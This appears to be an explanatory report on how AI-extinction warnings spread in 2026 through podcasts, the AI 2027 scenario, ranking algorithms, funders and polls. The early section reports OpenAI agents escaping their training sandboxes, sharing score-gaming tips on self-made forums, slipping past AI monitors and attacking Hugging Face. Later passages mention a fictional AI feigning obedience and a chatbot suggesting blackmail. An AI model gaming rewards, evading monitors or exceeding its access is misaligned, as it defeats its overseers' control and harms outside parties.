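Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. He appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2026 and told Rogan that the attack on Hugging Face had prompted him to contact the show. The episode came out on the day Coxon resigned, so Kokotajlo had presumably been seeking a large audience before the resignation. ContentGrip nevertheless presents his appearance as part of the wave that followed the resignation, which made it easier for people with similar views to be heard.

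ИноСМИ headlined its Russian translation of the conversation *Можем все погибнуть* ("We could all die", 2026), but the conversation opens with a detailed account of a security failure. According to Kokotajlo, in May 2026 some of OpenAI's agents got out of the closed environments where the company was training them and set up a forum, where they exchanged tips on getting higher scores. OpenAI noticed only when the forum crashed under the number of messages. The company closed the loophole and restarted the system, but a day or two later agents had built another forum. This second group reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face.

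His explanation was fairly mundane. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, many of which were broken and couldn't be solved as intended. The agents then searched the company's systems for another way to get a high mark. He guessed that a million agents, or perhaps a hundred thousand, were running inside OpenAI at any moment. A few thousand employees couldn't watch them all, so the company relied on other AI systems to flag trouble, but those systems worked badly for this group of agents. He added that OpenAI had been vague about the details and that it was unclear who had known what, and when.

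Rogan didn't dispute this account, but his questions brought out some of its limits. Kokotajlo told him that OpenAI hadn't made the exercises impossible on purpose. When Rogan asked whether the company had failed to foresee the escape or had been careless, Kokotajlo leaned toward saying it had been somewhat careless. Rogan then asked whether he felt like the person at the start of *The Terminator* whom nobody listens to. Kokotajlo said yes, and also compared himself to the man with the gun who guards the raptors in *Jurassic Park*.

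The film comparison outlasted the technical explanation. *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (West, 2026), a celebrity news story from September 30, quotes Rogan telling the comedian Sam Morril that AI is "*The Terminator* on steroids and also *The Matrix*". Rogan still mentioned that AI systems were "breaking into websites", and asked what would happen when they took over the power grid. The quoted passage doesn't mention broken exercises or poor monitoring, the parts of the story that an engineer could fix.

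Rogan had not become a campaigner, though. On September 17, Scribner (2026) reported in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* his "crazy hope" that AI would become able to take over government work. This is close to what Kokotajlo fears. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, he warned that about ten artificial minds might get to "decide almost everything", and that nobody knew how to specify their values. Within about a week, Rogan's listeners heard both ideas from the same trusted host.

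### The part that everyone sees

Podcasters write titles and descriptions to win listeners, and many people see nothing else of an episode. In July 2026 Kokotajlo gave The Diary Of A CEO a two-hour interview, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The full title gives a 70 percent chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but the description changes this to a 70 percent chance that AI "leads to human extinction". The *New York Times* had reported his figure in 2024 as the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, which includes disasters that people survive. Other websites also copy podcast descriptions, and this one appears on the site of Black Country Radio, a local station in England.

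In November 2026 Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI and had recently joined its board. The title was "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". According to the summary by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, his guest put the chance of superintelligence that powerful within a year at one in three, and only if nobody slowed down. The condition matters. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a slowdown, and that a slowdown would rule out such a system for the year, should put the overall chance at

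0.6 × 1/3 = 20 percent.

The forecast is also about AI's capabilities rather than its actions. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) opens with a "meaningful risk of AI taking over" within 6 to 12 months, which sounds more like a forecast of what AI would do. But Mowshowitz then quotes Patel's summary with its condition, tells readers which passages are paraphrased, and recommends the whole interview. A written summary by someone who has listened to the whole interview can preserve much of what was said.

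A one-minute extract can't include both a guest's most striking sentence and a condition stated ten minutes earlier. But clips don't always show the most frightening part of an interview. 80,000 Hours opened its Kokotajlo episode with a 37-second extract of the passage about ten minds, which is about power and doesn't predict that everyone will die. No study seems to have compared a large sample of clips about AI with the interviews they came from, so it's unclear how often clips make the claim stronger.

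Descriptions can also soften titles. The Center for Humane Technology's *Daniel Kokotajlo Forecasts the End of Human Dominance* has a bleak title, but in the description the hosts tell listeners they "don't have to agree with Daniel's specific forecast" to see that the incentives around AI are dangerous.

### Hosts who argued back

Some hosts gave critics as much time as they gave the people issuing warnings. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* put Kokotajlo in a two-hour debate with Gary Marcus, who argued that AI had not solved basic problems he had identified in 2001. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed a skeptic about what the summer's incidents did and did not show. Her title is blunter than the one on *The Diary Of A CEO*, which gave a probability.

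On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, the host asked Kokotajlo to answer criticism from other AI policy researchers. He also asked why Kokotajlo had already changed his mind about how likely governments were to adopt his group's latest plan.

Patel is unusual because he now expects superintelligence by 2030 himself. After he published an essay saying so, he recorded *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). It starts with a reader who used AI every day at work, was "not seeing" the progress Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. Three days later Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He had expected a debate, but reports that they agreed more than he anticipated. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that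 AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent. Few newspapers would have built a story around such a small disagreement, but an audience learns more from it about the range of informed opinion than from a debate between a fervent believer and someone who dismisses the idea.

### A story with dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a long scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and each generation helps build the next. The fourth turns against its makers while pretending to obey. Readers then choose between two endings. In one, the company slows down and humanity survives. In the other, AI kills everyone in mid-2030 with biological weapons, to make room for solar panels and data centers.

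Eli Lifland and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to fill a gap. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they hadn't found good scenarios that tried to play the whole thing through. Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge unprecedented events by constructing stories, and *AI 2027* gave readers a story of this kind ready-made.

Such detail can make a prediction seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to judge the chances of events in the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension.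 Yet the typical answers were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

Readers can make the same mistake with a scenario that has dozens of steps. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole story has only a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power), even though each step is likely. The authors could reply that they never called the whole story probable, and that mistakes are easier to find in a detailed scenario than in a vague warning. By the summer of 2026 they had compared the scenario with actual progress and judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed it described, a check nobody could run on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

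Podcasts spread the scenario from the day it came out. Patel introduced the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* as a walk through every month "until the 2027 intelligence explosion", as if the date were settled, though he also said that he had come in skeptical and tested his objections on two of the authors. A month later, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Kokotajlo when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) also ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In the interview, Kokotajlo said that the scenario was one possibility among many and that by then he was guessing 2028.

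80,000 Hours turned the *AI 2027* scenario into a half-hour film that drew millions of views on YouTube. The BBC used AI tools to generate scenes from the scenario, and introduced *AI 2027* as a paper predicting that AI would go rogue in 2027 and lead to extinction within a decade. The BBC's introduction left out the ending in which the company slows down and humanity survives.

The scenario also reached the White House. Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) also notes this. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. In the scenario's ending where everyone dies, the company keeps going because of a race with China. Vance had read this, but still took the race as a reason not to pause.

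In July 2026, the group behind *AI 2027* gave Axios an early look at a second essay, which calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The group now fits Kuran and Sunstein's definition of an availability entrepreneur, because it has a policy to promote and chose a news outlet to launch it, whereas *AI 2027* alone could pass for a forecast that happened to be vivid.

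### What happened to the uncertainty

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is the forecast's mode, meaning the single most likely year for the main events. The median is the date by which an event has a 50 percent chance of having happened, and it can be much later. When *AI 2027* appeared, neither Kokotajlo's nor Lifland's median was 2027, though Kokotajlo's had been until early in the year of publication. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030 and smaller chances after that. The mode is 2027, but there is an 80 percent chance that superintelligence does not arrive that year, and the median falls in 2030.

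AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the authors' medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental work:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
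| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

On publication day, one author's median was one year after the year in the title, and another's was four years after it. Both then pushed their dates back, Kokotajlo by less than three years and Lifland by about four.

Newspapers reported a bigger retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a *Guardian* story, contrasted the 2027 date with a "new horizon" of 2034 for superintelligence. The authors objected that the *Guardian* and others had compared an old mode with output from a new model that used median settings. Several papers had also mistaken the model's default display, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's view. The authors accepted some of the blame for not publishing their old medians or new modes prominently. The Irish Examiner did keep the important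 qualification that the death of all humans came in "one possible ending".

An Inc. article that a blogger reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) did much worse. It opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, nobody dies until three years after that date, and the article ignored the ending in which people survive. It then accused the scenario's writers of going back on a firm prediction they had never made.

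The correction spread less widely than the mistakes. Months later it had 65 likes on the group's own newsletter. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its dates again under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and by November Kokotajlo's median was earlier than in January. Patel summarized Kokotajlo's estimate as a chance above 50 percent before 2029, but even he wrote a few lines later that "Daniel, of course, expects superintelligence next year".

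Long interviews preserved the doubt better than news articles did. A summary of the 80,000 Hours conversation, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, calls the scenario "plausible" and says that human-level AI could arrive by 2029. But it is hard for such caveats to overcome a title with a specific year in it. A title with only an approximate date would have given reporters no missed deadline to write about, but it would also have attracted far fewer readers.

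### What ranking rewards

In spring 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, published much of the code that chose posts for its main feed. The software estimated how likely a user was to react to a post in each of several ways, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose that 10 percent of users would like a calm post about AI and 0.1 percent would reply to it, while 3 percent would like an infuriating one and 1 percent would reply:

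calm post: (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.001) = 0.064

infuriating post: (0.5 × 0.03) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.15

The infuriating post scores more than twice as high, though fewer people like it. The calculation favors posts that get replies and doesn't measure fear or outrage, so a reply of "this is nonsense" to a warning about extinction raises the warning's score as much as a reply that agrees. X has changed its software since, so these weights can't explain Coxon's audience in 2026.

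Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the effect of Twitter's software for choosing posts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users and compared the posts the software chose for each person with the latest posts from accounts that person followed. Among political posts, 62 percent of those the software chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the others, and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38 percent. The users did not prefer the political posts the software chose for them.

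Ranking can also change how people feel. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people more or less partisan hostility changed their feelings toward the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. That is a small change, but the trial lasted only ten days.

The evidence on what users choose to share or click is less consistent. William Brady and colleagues (2017) studied about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with a 20 percent increase in retweets. Jason Burton and colleagues (2021) did not find this pattern reliably in other sets of tweets, and showed that a similar analysis could also link the letters X, Y and Z to more retweets. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) had stronger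 evidence, because the website Upworthy had randomly shown its readers different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, but words associated with fear slightly lowered it.

None of these studies tested AI content, and anger at a political opponent is different from fear of a machine. If their results carry over to AI, they suggest that accusations spread better than frightening forecasts. "Gambling with our lives" is both an accusation and a forecast, since it names a danger and blames two companies for it. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, Coxon's post had 700,000 likes at 140 million views, or one like for every 200 views. If X's software still learns mainly from people who react, that small minority strongly influenced what everyone else saw.

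Short video is harder for outsiders to study because ranking can depend as much on how long someone watches as on whether they press a button, and only the platform has the data on watch time. The software may not distinguish a person who watches a clip of Yudkowsky to the end in terror from one who watches it to laugh at him. To find out whether ranking favors the extinction claim, researchers would have to repeat Milli's comparison with posts and clips about AI, separating predictions of extinction from complaints about jobs and praise for new models.

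## Who paid to spread the message, and how much coordination was there?

The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have paid for most of the known philanthropic work on the dangers of AI. Most of the traceable money went to research and training, and documented spending on publicity is far smaller. Some critics have counted all of this money as spending on a propaganda campaign. The groups that receive it share beliefs, donors and advisers, and some have planned particular videos and announcements together. There is no public evidence that anyone directs them all.

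### Four kinds of spending

Research grants pay people to test AI systems and look for ways to control them. Policy money supports think tanks, advisers in government offices, lobbying and election campaigns. Journalism grants train reporters or cover their salaries. Publicity money pays for advertising, sponsored videos and public relations, and is the only one of these four kinds of funding meant mainly to persuade the general public.

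| Kind of spending | A documented example | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Grants by Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, 2025 | Over $150 million |
| Policy and elections | Money raised by Public First Action, to June 2026 | $80 million |
| Journalism | The Tarbell Center's fundraising target for 2026 | $6.4 million |
| Publicity | The Future of Life Institute's plan for funding online creators | $1.2 million a year |

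Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a foundation known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). The foundation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due to get $68 million over three years. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training post at the foundation, puts the technical team's grants alone at more than $150 million in 2025.

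The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven funders. Their giving adds up to about $550 million for 2025, including $400 million from Coefficient, and is expected to reach about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money is listed twice. One newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It was expected to give $250 million, which would make it one of the largest funders of AI safety.

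Spending on publicity is harder to trace. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on content about AI safety. A year of that spending would equal about a third of one percent of what Coefficient committed in 2025. The institute also recommended $250,000 for its *AI Narrative Project* (2026), to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media".

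Spending on publicity must be higher. The Center for AI Safety announced video advertisements and influencer deals without giving a budget. Fieldbuilding grants can also pay for publicity. For years, Open Philanthropy was the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which made the half-hour film of *AI 2027*. As the Inquirer notes, donors also spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

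### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. In her October 2026 map, she combines past grants, transfers between organizations and projected spending into a total of $2.879 billion. She attributes about $2.034 billion of it, or 71 percent, to Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient's own figures make a sum of that size plausible. Its commitments for 2024, 2025 and 2026 come to about $1.5 billion. But two-thirds of that is the 2026 figure, which was still partly a forecast when the foundation published it. Commitments can also take years to spend. Epoch's $68 million has to last for three years, and Redwood's grant for two.

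Money that passes through several organizations can be counted more than once. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a fund, which passes $8 million to a smaller fund, which gives $6 million to a laboratory. Adding up what each organization received gives $24 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. The funder bulletin mentions real cases where this could happen, such as Coefficient's donations to BlueDot Impact, a training group that now makes its own grants. Announcements can overlap too. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) described Redwood as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, while the foundation's own post puts the figure at more than $70 million. Adding the two might count the same money twice.

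Even without these errors, the total would not measure spending on persuasion, because most of the identifiable money pays for work such as testing models and training researchers. Some research does supply campaigners with material, as Weiss-Blatt's defenders could reply. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, the incident that Coxon thought had made people listen to him. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail. The video drew few viewers until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper, and then it drew 10 million views. But Anthropic had paid for that experiment, and nobody would put the company's research budget on a map of campaign spending. It makes no more sense to count all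 of Redwood's budget as publicity.

The map is useful for judging a funder's influence. If one foundation provides 71 percent of a field's money, that foundation's opinions matter a great deal, whatever the grants pay for.

### Sacks's billion

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in November 2025. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it, and called the funding "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

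Sacks was relying on an earlier estimate by Weiss-Blatt, who had said that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Sacks left out the word "study." *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, preserves a post in which Weiss-Blatt explains her arithmetic. She had two tallies, $500 million and $883 million, that did not include $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

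The institute received that $665 million, nearly all of it in a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. An organization may take decades to spend such a gift. If the institute granted some of it to groups already in the tallies, the total would include that part twice.

As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways, including their politics, press and recent economic growth, so the gap doesn't show what effect the donations had. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people's fears about AI are of cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had spent a billion dollars to make Americans afraid of extinction, they achieved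 little for the money.

Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and also expected AI to speed up science and economic growth. That slightly understates its role, since it had also funded groups that wanted very strict regulation. Sacks was not a neutral source either. He had long favored light regulation, and by April 2026 he had launched an AI super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

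### Reporters with outside salaries

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, places reporters in newsrooms and pays them. Fellows receive a stipend of up to $70,000 and nine months at an outlet such as the *Guardian*, Bloomberg or *Time*, according to *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising page on Manifund. The center had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype's Jaan Tallinn, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

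In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI complained to NBC about the salary of the reporter, a Tarbell fellow. The Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell, was one of the nonprofits in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that NBC then added a disclosure to the article. NBC should have included it from the start, but OpenAI apparently did not dispute the facts of the report.

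Tarbell says it has a "strict firewall" between its funders and its fellows' work, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Coefficient says it has no part in coverage decisions. Tarbell says on its donation page, *Tarbell*, that it refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists eleven funders. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors, and he noted that some of the fellows' scoops had been critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

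A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but it doesn't affect which subjects a newsroom can afford to cover. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. Tarbell is also open about wanting to change coverage as well as add staff. On its fundraising page, it lists journalists' skepticism about powerful AI as one of the problems it hopes to fix, and says AI should be covered at least as urgently as climate change. It hoped to support 10,000 stories by 2030. In *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a recruiting post for effective altruists, it said journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

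Sources sometimes help fund the reporters who interview them, too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation because Tarbell's reporters had read his papers before calling him and had asked critical questions. Readers might still want to know that an interviewee had helped fund the program. In September 2026 Tarbell returned the $28,650 it had raised on Manifund, after the site hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

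There is little evidence that the fellowships increased coverage of extinction. When the Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles, it found many about AI safety and regulation, but its examples were mostly about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, data security, cheating and energy use. The example closest to extinction was about the tendency of some models to pursue their own ends while misleading users. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other reporters at the same outlets, who may well have been writing the same stories. It also mentioned Open Philanthropy's $1 million grant to the *Argument*, an online magazine that later positively reviewed a book warning of human extinction, but the grant was for journalism about economic growth.

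### Sponsored videos

Safety groups have sometimes had a direct say in the content of creators' videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, had just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science program *SciShow* it sponsored got 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told the Inquirer, "There's this massive awareness gap with the public."

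Miotti sometimes does much more than pay. *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, a video by the animation channel Rational Animations, argues that AI with "God-like capabilities" would pose a significant risk of extinction. Miotti wrote the script with one of the channel's writers, and ControlAI gave extensive comments on several drafts. The video's announcement discloses all this.

The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for creators in San Francisco, didn't script its fellows' work but required 60 percent of what they published to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. The organizers report in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 11 fellows produced more than 260 pieces with an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. Spartz got more views than that total from the one video he had retitled.

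The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* requires the creators it funds to disclose that support in a way that suits their platform. In September 2026 it gave priority to content about the industry's "race-to-replace", recent incidents and the loss of control over AI, though creators still apply with their own ideas. YouTube has its own disclosure system for paid promotions, and Google's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* defines a sponsored video as one that a company has financed "in whole or in part". A label shows that somebody paid, but not how much or whether the sponsor worked on the script. It may also be lost when someone cuts a clip from the video and posts it elsewhere.

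Creators who took the money did not always share the view. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, said he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### What the other side spent

Spending on American elections is the easiest to compare, because both sides set up super PACs and report to the same regulator. Leading the Future, a network that wants lighter regulation of AI, had made $37.6 million of independent expenditures by late 2026, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology money in politics. Independent expenditures are spending for or against a candidate, which the candidate's campaign may not help plan. The Public First network, which wants stricter rules, had spent $23.3 million by the same count.

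| Category | For stricter rules or more attention to the risks | AI companies, investors and groups against strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures | $23.3 million (Public First) | $37.6 million (Leading the Future) |
| Large disclosed gifts | $20 million from Anthropic to Public First Action | $45 million from Meta to one committee; $12.5 million from each of four people to Leading the Future |
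| Affiliate with undisclosed donors | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Journalism | $6.4 million sought by Tarbell | $5 million from OpenAI for local news |
| Online media | $1.2 million a year planned for creators | OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN |

Money from the AI industry funded both sides of the election spending. Public First's largest known donor is an AI company, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that much of what its main super PAC raised that spring came from Anthropic's executives and employees. On the other side, NOTUS reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future. Their donations made up almost all of the $50.3 million the group reported to the regulator for 2025.

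Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The extra $75 million was not in the super PAC's filing and may have been pledges or money held by affiliates. Transfers between groups confuse the totals here, as they do on Weiss-Blatt's map. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million raised includes $5.5 million for an affiliate called Think Big, which had reported raising exactly that amount in late 2025, $5 million of it from Leading the Future. If this is the same money, the network's total is $5 million too high.

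Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), written for the *Intercept*, tracked both networks' spending, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the findings. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 percent of it for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost his race. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

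Meta paid for separate committees. Particle News' *AI-backed PACs flood 2026 primaries with cash while avoiding AI in ads* lists $45 million for one committee and $65 million for new partisan committees, though the two figures may overlap. It also found that ads from the AI-funded groups mostly left AI out and were about immigration, Donald Trump and health care. So very little of this money paid for arguments for or against the claim that AI could cause human extinction.

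OpenAI also funds journalism. In 2023 it gave $5 million, plus another $5 million in technical credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports a second $5 million. OpenAI also paid for four local newsrooms at Axios, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025). Most of the projects in OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* help newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell pays people to report on it. But a publisher that depends on OpenAI's money has a reason to avoid offending it, and critics have much the same worry about Tarbell. OpenAI also bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, as TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* reports.

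### From shared beliefs to central direction

People who accuse the safety groups of coordination may mean anything from sharing beliefs to taking orders. The groups plainly do share beliefs. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the editor Josh Marshall observed that effective altruists and members of related movements are everywhere, both in AI companies and among the people warning about them. People who share beliefs can arrive at the same message without speaking to each other.

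Shared donors are just as well documented. Coefficient has funded Tarbell and the Future of Life Institute, which has also funded Tarbell. Coefficient expected to spend about $1 billion of Moskovitz and Tuna's money in 2026 and to advise dozens of other funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which puts its AI staff at 70. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. A few people can therefore decide which ideas get money from several sources.

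There is firm evidence of coordinated timing only for particular events, such as the release of a letter to many signers at once. The claim that a public relations firm arranged interviews around Coxon's resignation rests on unnamed sources. Some commentators infer coordination from weaker evidence. In September 2026, *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) excerpted an editorial arguing that the panic "can't be organic" because in public relations "there are no accidents". But the attack on Hugging Face was in the news that summer, and many people could have reacted to it at the same time without a plan.

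There is evidence of central direction only within single projects and organizations. ControlAI helped write a script, and the Frame Fellowship set a quota. The super PAC networks are more centralized than anything known among the safety charities. Leading the Future, for example, moved $20 million to two affiliates in one quarter, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) shows Public First doing the same on a smaller scale.

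Weiss-Blatt wrote that the safety groups were "not a grassroots movement" but a top-down one. Her description is partly right about the money. Coefficient encourages groups to ask for more, and says it tries to help create organizations that ought to exist but don't. A donor that large can shape a field by choosing whom to fund, and groups that want its money may adjust what they say without being asked. This influence is much less direct than an order, and it can also make a message milder. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt those companies.

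The donors do have a stake in those companies. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on the companies' value. Yet the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, published its attack on Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading. It seems unlikely that Moskovitz would have let the campaign denounce one of his own investments at that moment if he was directing it.

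## Did the publicity change what the public and politicians think?

Publicity about the extinction claim has probably led more people to think AI could cause human extinction, but polls cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of AI's rapid progress. In experiments, people who read such warnings rate the danger somewhat higher immediately afterwards. Few people seem to treat the danger as a leading political issue. Politicians took up the claim in 2023 and again in September 2026, but by early December 2026 the US Congress had not passed a law in response.

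### Why views and polls can't settle it

View counts like Jacob Coxon's don't show how many people changed their minds. Polls come closer to measuring belief, but it is hard to tell from them why beliefs changed. Suppose the share of Americans worried about extinction from AI rose from 40 percent in August 2026 to 50 percent in October. Coxon's resignation might explain the rise, but so might the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown or higher electricity bills.

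The same problem affects 2023. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the simplest account of that year is that ChatGPT made people more interested in AI, which made them more concerned about extinction. If so, the open letters and the public's worry could have appeared together because both were reactions to ChatGPT.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads a warning. If those people then answer differently from the rest, the warning is probably the reason.

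### What a few headlines do

The largest experiments on the extinction claim tested whether it distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, as Timnit Gebru and other critics feared. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some people read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the topic would vary but the writing style would not.

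The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average difference, in points, between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group.

| What people rated | First measurement | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
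| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
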